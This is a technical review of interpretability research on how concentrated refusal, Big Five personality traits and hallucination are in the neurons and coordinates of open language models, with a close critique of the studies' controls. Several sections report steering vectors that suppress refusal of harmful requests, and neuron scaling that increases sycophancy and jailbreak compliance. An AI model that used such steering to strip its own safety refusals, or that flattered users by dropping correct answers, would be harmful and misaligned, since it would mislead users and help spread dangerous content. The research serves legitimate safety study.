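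Comparing the top coordinates with a random set also requires equal steering strength. The largest 12% of a random direction's coordinates hold half of its squared length, so a vector that keeps only those is 0.71 times as long as the original. A random 12% hold only 12% of the squared length, so that vector is 0.35 times as long. At the same multiplier, the top coordinates therefore steer with twice the strength, and they may have a larger effect for that reason alone. Rescaling both vectors to the same length removes this advantage. Testing a range of strengths is better, since one method may reach its best effect at a lower strength than the other. The answers must also stay coherent at every strength tested, because a model that writes nonsense will score low on most traits.

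Selected units need to be evaluated on examples that weren't used to choose them, because among 348,160 neurons with no connection to a trait, about 3,500 would pass a test at the 1% level by chance. Repeating the whole selection on resampled data shows whether the same units are selected again. The usual measure of agreement between two selected sets is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share seven units score $7/13 \approx 0.54$. Cavus and colleagues combine checks of this kind into a five-step protocol and treat an average Jaccard index below 0.7 as a warning.

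A signal can be real even when the neurons selected for it vary. Vankadaru and colleagues selected the 50 neurons most predictive of hallucination at different token positions and found that the sets shared between zero and about three neurons, depending on the model. Yet the pattern of activity across the top 500 neurons was very similar at those positions, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 on an index where 1 means the same geometry. Information about hallucination was present at each position, but it did not depend on a fixed list of neurons.

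## How concentrated is refusal, the behaviour measured most closely?

Refusal is easier to count than most traits because a model either answers a request or declines it, usually within the first few words. Experimenters can run hundreds of prompts and report the percentage refused. Two studies from 2026 measured how concentrated refusal is in coordinates, components and the connections between components.

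Both start from a refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. It therefore reflects how harmful the requests are as well as whether the model refuses. A persona vector is also a difference of averages, but it compares answers given under opposing system prompts.

### How many coordinates steering needs

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, set coordinates of the refusal direction to zero in three open models and measured how much of the steering effect remained. They used integrated gradients to average the gradient of the model's next-token preference from no steering to full steering, and zeroed the coordinates with the smallest averages. Most of the effect remained until they had zeroed about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma 2 2B, 96% in Llama 3.2 3B and 88% in Qwen 3 8B. That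 left roughly 350 of 2,304 coordinates in Gemma, 120 of 3,072 in Llama and 500 of 4,096 in Qwen.

They compared this rule with two simpler ones, dropping coordinates at random and dropping the smallest first. The table gives their results for Gemma on harmful requests they had not used to choose the coordinates. Each entry is the success rate of steering towards less refusal. Without steering, the rate was 0.01.

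| Coordinates kept | Random choice | Largest entries | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 67% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 47% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 16% | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Across the models, dropping coordinates at random did little harm up to about 40%, and dropping the smallest did little harm up to about 80%. Both results have a simpler explanation than the one Cheng and colleagues suggest for the first, which is that many coordinates carry the refusal signal redundantly. If the remaining coordinates hold a share $p$ of the direction's squared length, the shortened vector moves the activation $p$ times as far along the original direction. Dropping 40% at random leaves $p \approx 0.60$. Dropping the smallest 80% of a random direction's coordinates leaves $p \approx 0.65$, by the Gaussian calculation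 in the previous section. So both methods start to fail at about the same $p$.

The rest of the table fits this account too. If the direction's coordinates have a roughly Gaussian distribution, as Siu and colleagues observed at a nearby layer of Gemma, the largest 16% hold 58% of its squared length. In Gemma, those coordinates scored 0.74. Random sets holding 47% and 67% of the squared length scored 0.60 and 0.84, and interpolating between them predicts about 0.74 for a set holding 58%. The largest 5% should hold 28%, for which interpolating between random sets predicts 0.28, and the measured score was 0.29. The size of a coordinate seems to have mattered only through the length it contributed, and full-strength steering seems to have been stronger than it needed to be.

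Choosing 5% of the coordinates by gradient scored 0.65, while choosing the largest 5% scored 0.29, even though no set of that size can hold more squared length. Some coordinates therefore affect refusal more than their size suggests, which is the best evidence in either study that refusal is sparse in coordinates. However, gradients differ from coordinate to coordinate along any set of axes, so choosing by gradient would also give some advantage in a rotated model, and nobody has measured how much.

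The most extreme result comes from Llama, where Cheng and colleagues kept only 9 of the vector's 3,072 coordinates. On the unseen requests, steering towards less refusal scored 0.83 with these nine, 0.87 with the full vector and 0.13 with nine random coordinates. When steering towards more refusal, the full vector made the model refuse 97% of harmless requests, but the nine coordinates made it refuse only about 4%. The nine are therefore enough to reduce refusal but not to produce it, while steering with about 120 coordinates (4% of the total) still worked in both directions.

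Qwen shows a similar asymmetry with a different choice of coordinates. The largest 0.1% of coordinates in its refusal vector, about four, scored 0.44 for reducing refusal, half the full vector's score, but caused almost no extra refusal of harmless requests. In a random direction, the top 0.1% would hold only about 1% of the squared length. We would expect the outliers described earlier, which are large on all kinds of text, to produce a few very large coordinates with a disproportionate effect.

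Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors each for Gemma and Llama, one from examples of the desired answers and one from pairs of good and bad answers. Each model's three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, yet the coordinates chosen by gradient overlapped well beyond chance. This overlap may not be specific to refusal, because the gradient depends mainly on how later layers respond to each coordinate, and all three vectors were applied to the same model at the same layer. Choosing coordinates by gradient for an unrelated behaviour might yield many of the same ones, but the study did not test this.

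### How the direction compares with a random one

Siu and colleagues used a simpler method, keeping only the largest coordinates that together make up 95% of the direction's squared length. This kept about half of the coordinates, and steering with them worked about as well as steering with all of them. They conclude that refusal is partly aligned with the model's own axes. But as noted in the previous section, a random direction needs only slightly more coordinates to reach 95% of its squared length, or to reach 90%.

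| Direction | Coordinates for 90% of squared length | Coordinates for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 53% |
| Phi-4-mini | 43% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 43% | 54% |
| Random (Gaussian) | 44% | 55% |

Even the small gap between refusal and a random direction may come from outliers. If one coordinate held about a quarter of the squared length and the others were Gaussian, both of Gemma's figures would be close to those in the table. For Phi-4-mini, one coordinate holding 6 or 7% would be enough. Siu and colleagues found one extreme coordinate in each of these two models, and eight in Qwen3-4B.

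They ran two controls to show that the particular coordinates matter. In one, they steered with only the small coordinates that the 95% rule had left out. These make up almost half of the stream but produced only 1 to 14% of the full effect. However, they hold only 5% of the refusal direction's squared length, so the push along that direction was a twentieth of its normal strength, which should be too weak to work for any direction, sparse or not.

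In the other control, they applied a random rotation $Q$ to the refusal direction $r$, kept the largest coordinates of $Qr$, and steered the unrotated model with the result. The effect fell from about 100% of normal to between 1 and 11%, which they took as proof that the original axes are special. But $Qr$ is a random direction in the model's activation space. In a stream of 2,304 coordinates, the cosine between a random direction and $r$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so steering along $Qr$ would fail even with every coordinate kept. Its failure with half of them is therefore not evidence that the original axes are special.

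### What a fair rotation control would look like

A fair control rotates the activations and the weights along with the direction. By the theorem in *SliceGPT*, the rotated model behaves exactly as before, and its refusal direction is $Qr$. One then keeps the largest coordinates of $Qr$ and steers the rotated model. Nobody actually has to rebuild the model, because the same test amounts to steering the original one with

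$$u = Q^\top M Q\, r,$$

where $M$ sets all but the chosen coordinates to zero. If steering needs as many coordinates after a random rotation as before it, the original axes are not special.

The result at the 95% threshold is predictable because the coordinates of $Qr$ are close to Gaussian, so about 55% of them hold 95% of the squared length. The cosine between $u$ and $r$ is then $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.97$, and $u$ should steer almost as well as $r$. The 95% threshold therefore can't distinguish special axes from arbitrary ones. The comparison becomes informative when one keeps 5% of the coordinates or fewer. For the method of Cheng and colleagues, one would also have to recompute the gradients in the rotated axes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for stricter statistical tests in this field and lists random rotations of a representation among the controls researchers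 should run routinely.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a control of this kind on twelve models, though for properties of language rather than refusal. For each property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, they found the single coordinate that tracked it best and measured the correlation on new examples. They then rotated the activations at random and repeated the search. The original axes did better on average for every group of properties, but the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.05 higher. A rotation optimised for the purpose did far better than either. They also trained linear readouts of the properties, which put more of their weight on a few coordinates in the original axes than in rotated ones.

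This suggests that the axes of the residual stream are slightly special, and that part of the advantage of choosing coordinates by gradient may be real. An effect as small as the one de Varda and colleagues found would be hard to detect in a test that keeps half the coordinates.

### Components and connections

Rotating the stream doesn't change the number of components, so component-level results don't depend on the choice of axes. Siu and colleagues applied the steering separately to the output of each attention and MLP layer before the point where they had extracted the direction. They then dropped components one at a time until dropping another would reduce the steering effect by more than five percentage points, and tested the remaining set on new prompts.

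The sets had 13 of 27 components in Gemma, 11 of 29 in Phi-4-mini, 11 of 39 in Qwen3-4B and 10 of 35 in Mistral, or between 28 and 48%. Steering them kept 88 to 101% of the effect of steering the whole stream at one point. Also restricting the steering to half of the coordinates kept 86 to 99%. Attention layers made the largest single contributions to the refusal direction, while those of the MLP layers were smaller and more even. The study compares each set with the leftover components, not with random sets of the same size, so it is unclear how much better the chosen components are than an arbitrary third or half.

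Cheng and colleagues studied how the effect of steering travels from the steering layer to the output. They counted the edges that carry it, where an edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. To do this, they steered each model while holding all edges outside a chosen set at their unsteered values. Recovering 85% of the effect on next-token preferences required 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen, or 8 to 11%. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

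The important edges mainly affect what information attention heads carry over from earlier tokens, rather than how much the heads attend to each token. Steering lost 9% of its effect on average when Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights at their unsteered values, and 64% when they froze the information carried over. The edges they found for one refusal vector also worked for the other two, despite the low cosines between the vectors. These edge results are better evidence of concentration than the coordinate counts, because they come with a random comparison and don't depend on the axes of the stream. However, they concern the effect of an added vector, not refusal without steering.

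Sparser steering sometimes disturbed the model more. In Gemma, perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector, and 20.1 when Cheng and colleagues kept only 16% of the coordinates. Siu and colleagues, who limited the components as well as the coordinates, found that sparser steering disturbed the model less in most of their comparisons. In Phi-4-mini, steering every component lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 22 points, while steering only the selected set lowered it by two.

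### How a small sufficient set can coexist with redundancy

Two results from Siu and colleagues seem to conflict. When they steered all the candidate components, leaving out any one made almost no difference, so no single component was necessary. But when they steered only the final set chosen by their search, leaving out a component did reduce the effect.

Both results follow if steering works once the components' combined effect passes a threshold. Suppose that 27 components contribute equally and that steering succeeds with at least 60% of their total effect. Any 17 components are then enough. Steering still works without one of the 27, but once a search has cut the set to 17, removing another makes it fail. The ten left over also fail on their own, since they supply only 37% of the total. The final set looks special on all these tests, even though the components are interchangeable and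 more than eight million other sets of 17 would work equally well.

Real components are less interchangeable than that. When Siu and colleagues repeated the search three times per model, breaking near-ties at random, 8 to 12 components turned up in every run, including the original run. The average Jaccard index between runs was 0.66 to 0.88, depending on the model, though all the runs started from the same shortlist, which raises the overlap. Still, the final sets supply only 50 to 63% of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from components that can be left out when steering. In Qwen3-4B, steering only the components outside the set still succeeded 35% of the time.

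Searching for alternatives can turn up very different sets of edges for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They searched for a small set of edges that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each about 4% of the total. Both got every example right, but they shared only 96 edges.

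They also tested everything outside the first set. This remainder contains more than nine tenths of the second set, but it produced the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. So although the leftover units mostly failed in both refusal studies, they may still contain a working set that barely overlaps with the first. Neither study searched for one with a penalty on overlap.

Removing units one at a time can also leave a set that is larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a three-unit example in which removing any one unit breaks the circuit, but removing a particular two together does not. This can happen when two units cancel each other out. The 28 to 48% is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and Siu and colleagues claim only that their sets are sufficient.

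### What refusal can tell us about other traits

Refusal is close to a yes-or-no decision, so it looks sparser than a graded trait with the same internal structure would. If an intervention at 60% of its full strength is enough to change the decision, an experimenter can discard many coordinates or components without changing the score. Extraversion has no obvious threshold like this, so a judge who rates answers from 0 to 100 might notice a weaker effect at 60%, and the experimenter would report that the trait needs more coordinates or components.

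Even within refusal, results for one kind may not hold for another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, with a few pairs almost at right angles. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones, and found that the activations for the mistaken refusals needed substantially more directions to account for 80% of their variation. This shows that two behaviours that look the same from outside can differ inside the model, although the difference measured here is in dimension, not sparsity. Training can also change how widely refusal is spread, so the figures are specific to the models studied. Neither of the two main studies counted single neurons, although other researchers have searched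 for "safety neurons".

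## How many neurons does a personality trait involve?

Published counts of the neurons involved in one personality trait in Llama 3 8B range from about 1,400 to about 43,000. A slightly older count, for safety, shows how researchers arrive at such numbers.

### An early count: safety neurons

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of three open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, to avoid harmful answers. They ran each original model and its trained copy on the same text, recorded every neuron's activation at every token, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed. To test the top-ranked neurons, they had the original model generate text and, at each token, replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the trained copy.

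Copying 20,000 neurons brought the original model to over 90% of the trained model's safety score on one set of hostile prompts. Copying random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. The 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of those in Llama 2 7B, 4.4% in Mistral 7B and 2.9% in Gemma 7B. The 90% figure slightly overstates the effect, since the original models already gave some safe answers. The copied neurons restored 81% of the improvement from training in Gemma, 97% in Mistral and just over 100% in Llama 2.

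Safety rose gradually as Chen and colleagues copied more neurons, so 20,000 is a convenient cutoff rather than the edge of a distinct group. The set is not specific to safety, since about 15,000 neurons ranked high for both safety training and helpfulness training. Copying these neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made the second model more helpful and less safe. The training method also favours finding an effect in neurons. It could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so any change in behaviour had to begin there.

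### How NPTI picks neurons and sets their values

Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons behind the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Their method, NPTI, edits neurons while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. It relies on a detail that the simple MLP formula given earlier leaves out. Llama 3 and most other recent models use a gated MLP,

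$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron is now the product of two numbers, a gate $g_i = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)_i$ and a second factor from $W_{\text{up}}x$. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. NPTI reads and edits only their gates.

1. For each trait, the model answers about 36,000 questions about situations in which people with opposite personalities would act differently, such as whether to approach an influential stranger at a party. It answers under a description of a person high in the trait and under a description of a person low in it.
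2. For each neuron, the researchers compute the share of generated tokens at which the gate is above zero. They call the difference between the two shares $\delta_i$.
3. Neurons with $\delta_i$ above 10 percentage points form the high-trait set. Those below −10 points form the low-trait set.
4. To strengthen the trait, they raise the gates in the high-trait set and keep those in the low-trait set from going above zero:

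$$g_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} g_i + \gamma\,a_i\,f(\delta_i) & \text{high-trait neurons}\\ \min(0,\,g_i) & \text{low-trait neurons}\end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's usual gate values, and $\gamma$, set to 1.4 for Llama 3, controls the strength. To weaken the trait, the two sets swap roles.

Suppose a neuron's gate is positive on 40% of tokens in extraverted answers and on 25% in introverted ones. Then $\delta = 0.15$ and $f(\delta) = 0.5$. If its 95th percentile is 2, NPTI adds $1.4 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 1.4$ to the gate at every token. The factor $f(\delta)$ is 0.38 for a neuron that barely passes the threshold and 0.82 for one with a difference of 30 percentage points.

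GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well the edited model's answers expressed the intended pole of a trait. Deng and colleagues added the average ratings for the two poles, so the highest possible total is 10. An unedited model should get about 6, because answers that rate 4 for extraversion rate 2 for introversion. NPTI averaged 9.43 over the five traits. Prompting with a detailed description of the personality also averaged 9.43, though its scores varied more from answer to answer, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61.

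Deng and colleagues report around 20,000 neurons. Zheng and colleagues, who reran the method, count high-trait and low-trait neurons separately and find an average of 21,223 and 22,140. Every edit raises the activations of one set and silences the other, so it changes about 43,000 neurons, or 9.5% of the model's neurons. Most of them are in the later layers, but editing neurons in the middle layers had the largest effect. The number of selected neurons in a layer is therefore a poor guide to their influence.

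### How DPN-LE gets by with fewer

Zheng and colleagues suspected that many of these neurons have little to do with personality and that editing them damages the model. Their own method, DPN-LE, works on the full product of the gate and the second factor, written $u_i$ below.

1. They combine 1,000 questions per trait with descriptions of people high and low in it. They record $u_i$ at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute the mean difference $s_i$ between high and low prompts.
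2. They keep the neurons that pass both of the tests described earlier, with Cohen's $d$ above 0.8 or below −0.8 and $|s_i|$ in the top 0.5%.
3. To strengthen the trait they set $u_i \leftarrow u_i + \gamma s_i$ for all the selected neurons, and to weaken it they subtract $\gamma s_i$ instead. At $\gamma = 1$, each selected neuron moves by exactly the average gap between the two kinds of prompt.

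They edit only the last 20 of the model's 32 layers, where high-trait and low-trait prompts form clearly separate clusters. On average, they select 711 high-trait and 713 low-trait neurons, or 1,424 in total. Their figure of 0.5% is the share of the 286,720 neurons in the edited layers. The same neurons make up 0.31% of all 458,752 neurons in the model, and each set alone makes up about 0.16%.

The magnitude cut-off largely sets this number in advance. The top 0.5% of a layer is 72 neurons, and the test on Cohen's $d$ removes only 1 to 4% of them. On its own, that test would select an average of 29% of the neurons in the first edited layer. If the same share passed in the other 19 layers, the total would be about 83,000 neurons, nearly twice as many as NPTI edits. One likely reason so many pass is that all the prompts end in the same token, which keeps the spread within each group small and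 makes Cohen's $d$ large.

### What the comparison shows

The table compares the two methods on Llama 3 8B. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The unedited model solved 75% of the GSM8K problems. The losses come from Zheng and colleagues' tests and are in percentage points, averaged over the five traits.

| | NPTI | DPN-LE, best strength for each trait | DPN-LE, strength 0.8 |
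|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons edited | about 43,000 | 1,424 | 1,424 |
| Trait score (out of 10) | 9.43 | 9.11 | 8.02 |
| Fluency (out of 10) | 9.86 | 9.08 | 9.85 |
| GSM8K loss, high direction | 16.0 | not reported | 10.3 |
| GSM8K loss, low direction | 40.8 | not reported | 5.1 |
| TriviaQA loss, high direction | 5.1 | not reported | 6.2 |
| TriviaQA loss, low direction | 6.5 | not reported | 8.2 |

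Zheng and colleagues obtained the trait score of 9.11 by choosing the best strength for each trait and direction, but they measured the smaller losses in ability at a strength of 0.8. At that strength, the trait score is only halfway from 6 to 10, while NPTI's is 86% of the way. They conclude that sparse editing preserves ability better, but we would expect a weaker personality to reduce ability less however many neurons produce it.

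The two methods also push neurons differently. NPTI scales its push to the top of a neuron's usual range, even if the trait makes only a modest difference to that neuron. Because NPTI raises the gate, the effect on the neuron's output also depends on the second factor, which may change sign from one token to the next. DPN-LE pushes each neuron by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. Comparing the methods therefore can't isolate the effect of sparsity, because they also differ in which neurons and layers they change and in the kind and strength of the push.

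Even if the reported advantage is real, it is limited to maths. DPN-LE lost slightly more points than NPTI on TriviaQA in both directions. A variant that gives less weight to neurons with a smaller Cohen's $d$ did slightly better than NPTI on TriviaQA, losing 4.0 and 5.9 points.

NPTI's large losses on GSM8K are in doubt. Deng and colleagues, using the same model and strength, measured average losses of 1.0 points in the high direction and 2.6 in the low. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, edited the same model with a method closely related to NPTI and measured losses of 3.1 and 3.9 points. For low openness, the three teams measured losses of 66, 4 and 9.5 points, respectively. The gap probably comes from differences in how they posed the problems or scored the answers, but the papers do not show which.

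The personality itself may cause part of the loss. Wei and colleagues report that a model edited towards low openness sometimes refuses to engage with a request, and a refusal to do a maths problem would count as a wrong answer. In Deng and colleagues' tests, high neuroticism lowered the score on common-sense questions by 7 points, and the model's explanations became anxious and unsure. High conscientiousness slightly raised the scores on all their tests. An engineer cannot tell from a benchmark score alone whether an edit has damaged the model's ability to reason or produced a character who reasons carelessly.

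### Does editing more neurons do more damage?

NPTI selects more than twice as many neurons for openness as for conscientiousness, which allows a comparison of edits that differ in size but use the same method and strength. The neuron counts below include both sets, and the GSM8K losses are averaged over the high and low directions.

| Trait | Neurons NPTI edits | NPTI loss, Zheng's tests | NPTI loss, Deng's tests | DPN-LE loss |
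|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59,983 | 41.8 | 2.5 | 10.3 |
| Extraversion | 51,946 | 37.4 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| Agreeableness | 42,091 | 24.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 35,524 | 21.3 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 27,275 | 17.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The two teams disagree about the size of NPTI's losses, but in both sets of results, the losses are larger for traits with more edited neurons. This fits Zheng and colleagues' suspicion, but the comparison covers only five traits, and editing more neurons also makes the overall edit stronger. The losses also depend on the trait, since DPN-LE's range from 2 to 13 points even though it edits almost exactly the same number of neurons for every trait.

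A better test would vary the number of neurons and adjust the strength so that the edits are otherwise comparable. Two of Zheng and colleagues' results come close to this. With 72 neurons per layer at a strength of 1.2, DPN-LE scored 8.85 for the trait and 8.17 for fluency. With up to 287 neurons per layer at a strength of 1.0, it scored 8.63 and 8.13. Using up to four times as many neurons gave no stronger personality at about the same fluency. The trait difference of 0.2 is too small to show that the smaller set is better. Zheng and colleagues did not run GSM8K in this comparison.

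Neither team compared its neurons with random ones, although Chen and colleagues did this for safety, so we don't know how much of the damage to maths would come from pushing any 1,400 or 43,000 neurons equally hard.

### Recognising a trait, reporting it and showing it

A model can recognise a description of extraversion without behaving like an extravert. To study recognition, Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave seven open models the 60 statements of a Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each statement describes. A linear probe could read the answer from the residual stream about a fifth of the way through the layers, and in all later layers. In Llama 3 8B that is around layer 6, well before the point where Zheng and colleagues saw high and low prompts separate. The two findings are compatible because labelling a statement is a different task from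 preparing to answer in character, and because a trained probe can find information that does not show up as separate clusters in a plot.

To find selective neurons, Harada and Hamada ranked the statements by each neuron's activation and measured how consistently the statements about one trait ranked highest. The 1,000 most selective neurons for each trait in Llama 3 8B were concentrated in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Among the top 10% of neurons for each trait, any two traits shared far fewer than chance would predict. But this is not strong evidence that the traits use separate mechanisms, because the method itself pushes the overlap below chance: a neuron cannot rank both the extraversion statements and the openness statements above all others. They also chose and tested the neurons on the same 60 statements. With so few statements and hundreds of thousands of neurons, some neurons will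 look selective by luck.

They then forced selected neurons to extreme values, high for a target trait and low for the correct one. Editing the top 30% of neurons in layer 16 made the probe predict the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. But editing that layer alone almost never made the model write the target trait's name. Even when they edited the top 30% of neurons in the whole model, about 138,000, the model wrote the intended name at most about half the time. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, it often wrote "extraversion" instead. The probe reads the stream at the edited layer, so it detects the change there, whereas later layers can weaken the change before the model writes anything.

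Harada and Hamada did not measure the model's own personality, either by questionnaire or in conversation. Sun, Baek and Kim did both in *Personality Vector* (2025), when they reran NPTI on two newer models. They asked the questionnaire items as interview questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreeableness ranged only from 3.0 to 4.2 across NPTI's full range of strengths, compared with 1.1 to 4.9 when they added scaled weight changes from fine-tuning. Yet Deng and colleagues' edited model had scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreeableness on questions about concrete situations. The models and prompts differ, but the results suggest that NPTI's neurons affect how a model responds to a situation more than how it describes itself.

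Sun and colleagues also set all five traits at once. With NPTI, the intended levels had an average correlation of 0.43 with the questionnaire scores and 0.21 with the model's word choice when it described itself. With prompts, the drop was even larger, from 0.83 to 0.29, so the gap is not specific to neuron editing. It may come partly from the word measure, which counts words in categories such as "achievement" or "sadness" and will miss much of a personality.

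Zheng and colleagues also used a questionnaire to test how closely an edited model could match the answers of 300 real people. DPN-LE's total error over the five traits was 6.75, compared with 3.50 for NPTI and 7.03 for a descriptive prompt. NPTI had an advantage because it could use the same people's answers to a shorter questionnaire, so its lower error does not show that matching an individual takes more neurons.

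### Why the counts differ thirtyfold

The number of neurons each team counted depended largely on the cut-off it chose. Deng and colleagues chose 10 percentage points because fluency levelled off there while the trait score was still high. Lowering the threshold selected more neurons, raised the trait score and reduced fluency, with no sudden change to mark where the relevant neurons ended. Zheng and colleagues chose the top 0.5% by a similar compromise. Their distribution for openness in the first edited layer is smooth, with the absolute value of Cohen's $d$ exceeding 0.5 for 60% of the neurons, 0.8 for 40% and 1.0 for 30%.

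The number of neurons that respond to a trait is also different from the number one has to push to produce it. If an edit changes the neurons in a set $S$ by amounts $\Delta u_i$, it adds

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i \in S} \Delta u_i\,w_i$$

to the residual stream at that layer, where $w_i$ is the neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$. A few neurons with large pushes can add much the same vector as many neurons with small ones. Ranking by the size of the mean difference, as DPN-LE does, favours neurons that can take a large push. With only 14 neurons per layer, fewer than 300 in total, DPN-LE still raised the trait score from about 6 to 7.55. The sparse probe for hallucination described earlier kept fewer than ten neurons, but it only had to detect a behaviour, which can take fewer neurons still.

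The count also depends on the questions. Wei and colleagues applied NPTI's 10-point rule separately to questions on 30 topics, from fashion to philosophy, and selected different neurons for each. In their plots of how often the selected neurons were active, two topics within one trait could lie as far apart as two different traits. But a neuron that responds to clothing will be more active in answers about fashion whether or not its link with the trait has changed. Choosing neurons to suit the topic of each question raised the average trait score from 9.43 to 9.59. Human judges also preferred the results to NPTI's, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.62 among four methods. The gain suggests that a single list for all topics includes some neurons that matter little for a given question, and perhaps misses others that matter more.

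All these edits show that changing certain neurons is enough to change a trait, but not that the trait depends on those neurons. Deng and colleagues silence the neurons for the opposite pole, but they also raise the activity of those for the target pole, so we can't tell from their scores what silencing alone would do. If silencing all 1,407 neurons that DPN-LE selects for agreeableness left a model's ordinary agreeableness intact, other neurons would have to be producing it too.

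## Are the neurons that a search picks out the only ones that carry the trait?

A search for neurons returns a list even if many other neurons carry the same information. Hallucination, the tendency to state false things as if they were known, is a good test case because several teams have repeated the search. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the original search on six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, and that the same neurons make the model too compliant.

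### How the search works

1. The model answers each of a large set of trivia questions (TriviaQA) ten times. The researchers keep 1,000 questions that it always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong.
2. GPT-4o marks the tokens that state the answer itself, such as a name, so that filler words do not dilute the signal.
3. At each token, every neuron gets a score called CETT, which compares the vector it adds to the stream with the output of its whole layer:

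$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert u_j\,w_j\rVert_2}{\lVert \text{MLP}(x)\rVert_2},$$

where $u_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The researchers average the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens.

4. They train an L1-penalised probe to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from everything else. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons.

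CETT compares only the lengths of the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. If two neurons add large vectors that cancel out, both score high even though together they change nothing. A high score therefore shows that a neuron adds a large vector, but doesn't show that the neuron affects the answer.

The H-neurons made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons, depending on the model. There were roughly ten in Llama 3.1 8B and 160 in Mistral 7B. Probes on the H-neurons classified 70 to 84% of TriviaQA responses correctly, compared with 56 to 68% for probes on equally many random neurons. They also did better on biomedical questions. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that do not exist, where the H-neuron probe scored 43% and the random-neuron probe 51%.

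### What happens when the neurons are scaled

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the models ran, and measured compliance on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question rests on a false premise | The model answers without correcting it |
| FaithEval | The prompt contains false information | The model adopts it |
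| Sycophancy | The user doubts a correct answer | The model switches to a wrong one |
| Jailbreak | A harmful request comes with text meant to bypass safety training | The model gives harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, going from full suppression to triple strength raised compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady; in Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, sycophancy rose and then fell.

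Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons for detection but did not report a comparison for scaling. Nguyen made that comparison on Gemma 3 4B in a blog post, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*. Scaling up 38 H-neurons raised compliance on FaithEval by 6.3 points, while scaling random neurons had no clear effect.

Nguyen's jailbreak results depend on how long the answers can be. With answers cut off at 256 tokens, the limit that Gao and colleagues used, scaling raised the share of harmful answers by 6.2 points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and not statistically significant. At low $\alpha$ the model opened with long disclaimers, so the shorter limit often cut the answer off before the harmful part. But the harmful answers did become more dangerous, with the share of highly actionable ones rising from 3.8% to 14.0%.

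### Are the selected neurons unique?

Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using TriviaQA, the biomedical question set BioASQ, and the general-knowledge set NQ-Open. Detection replicated: AUROC in Gemma was 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63 on the three sets, and slightly lower in MedGemma. But their probe, which used a penalty strength fixed in advance, kept only nine neurons for TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues had tuned the penalty strength and found about 35 in the same model.

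They then applied the five checks of their protocol, whose thresholds they describe as rules of thumb. The table shows the results of the first three checks for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
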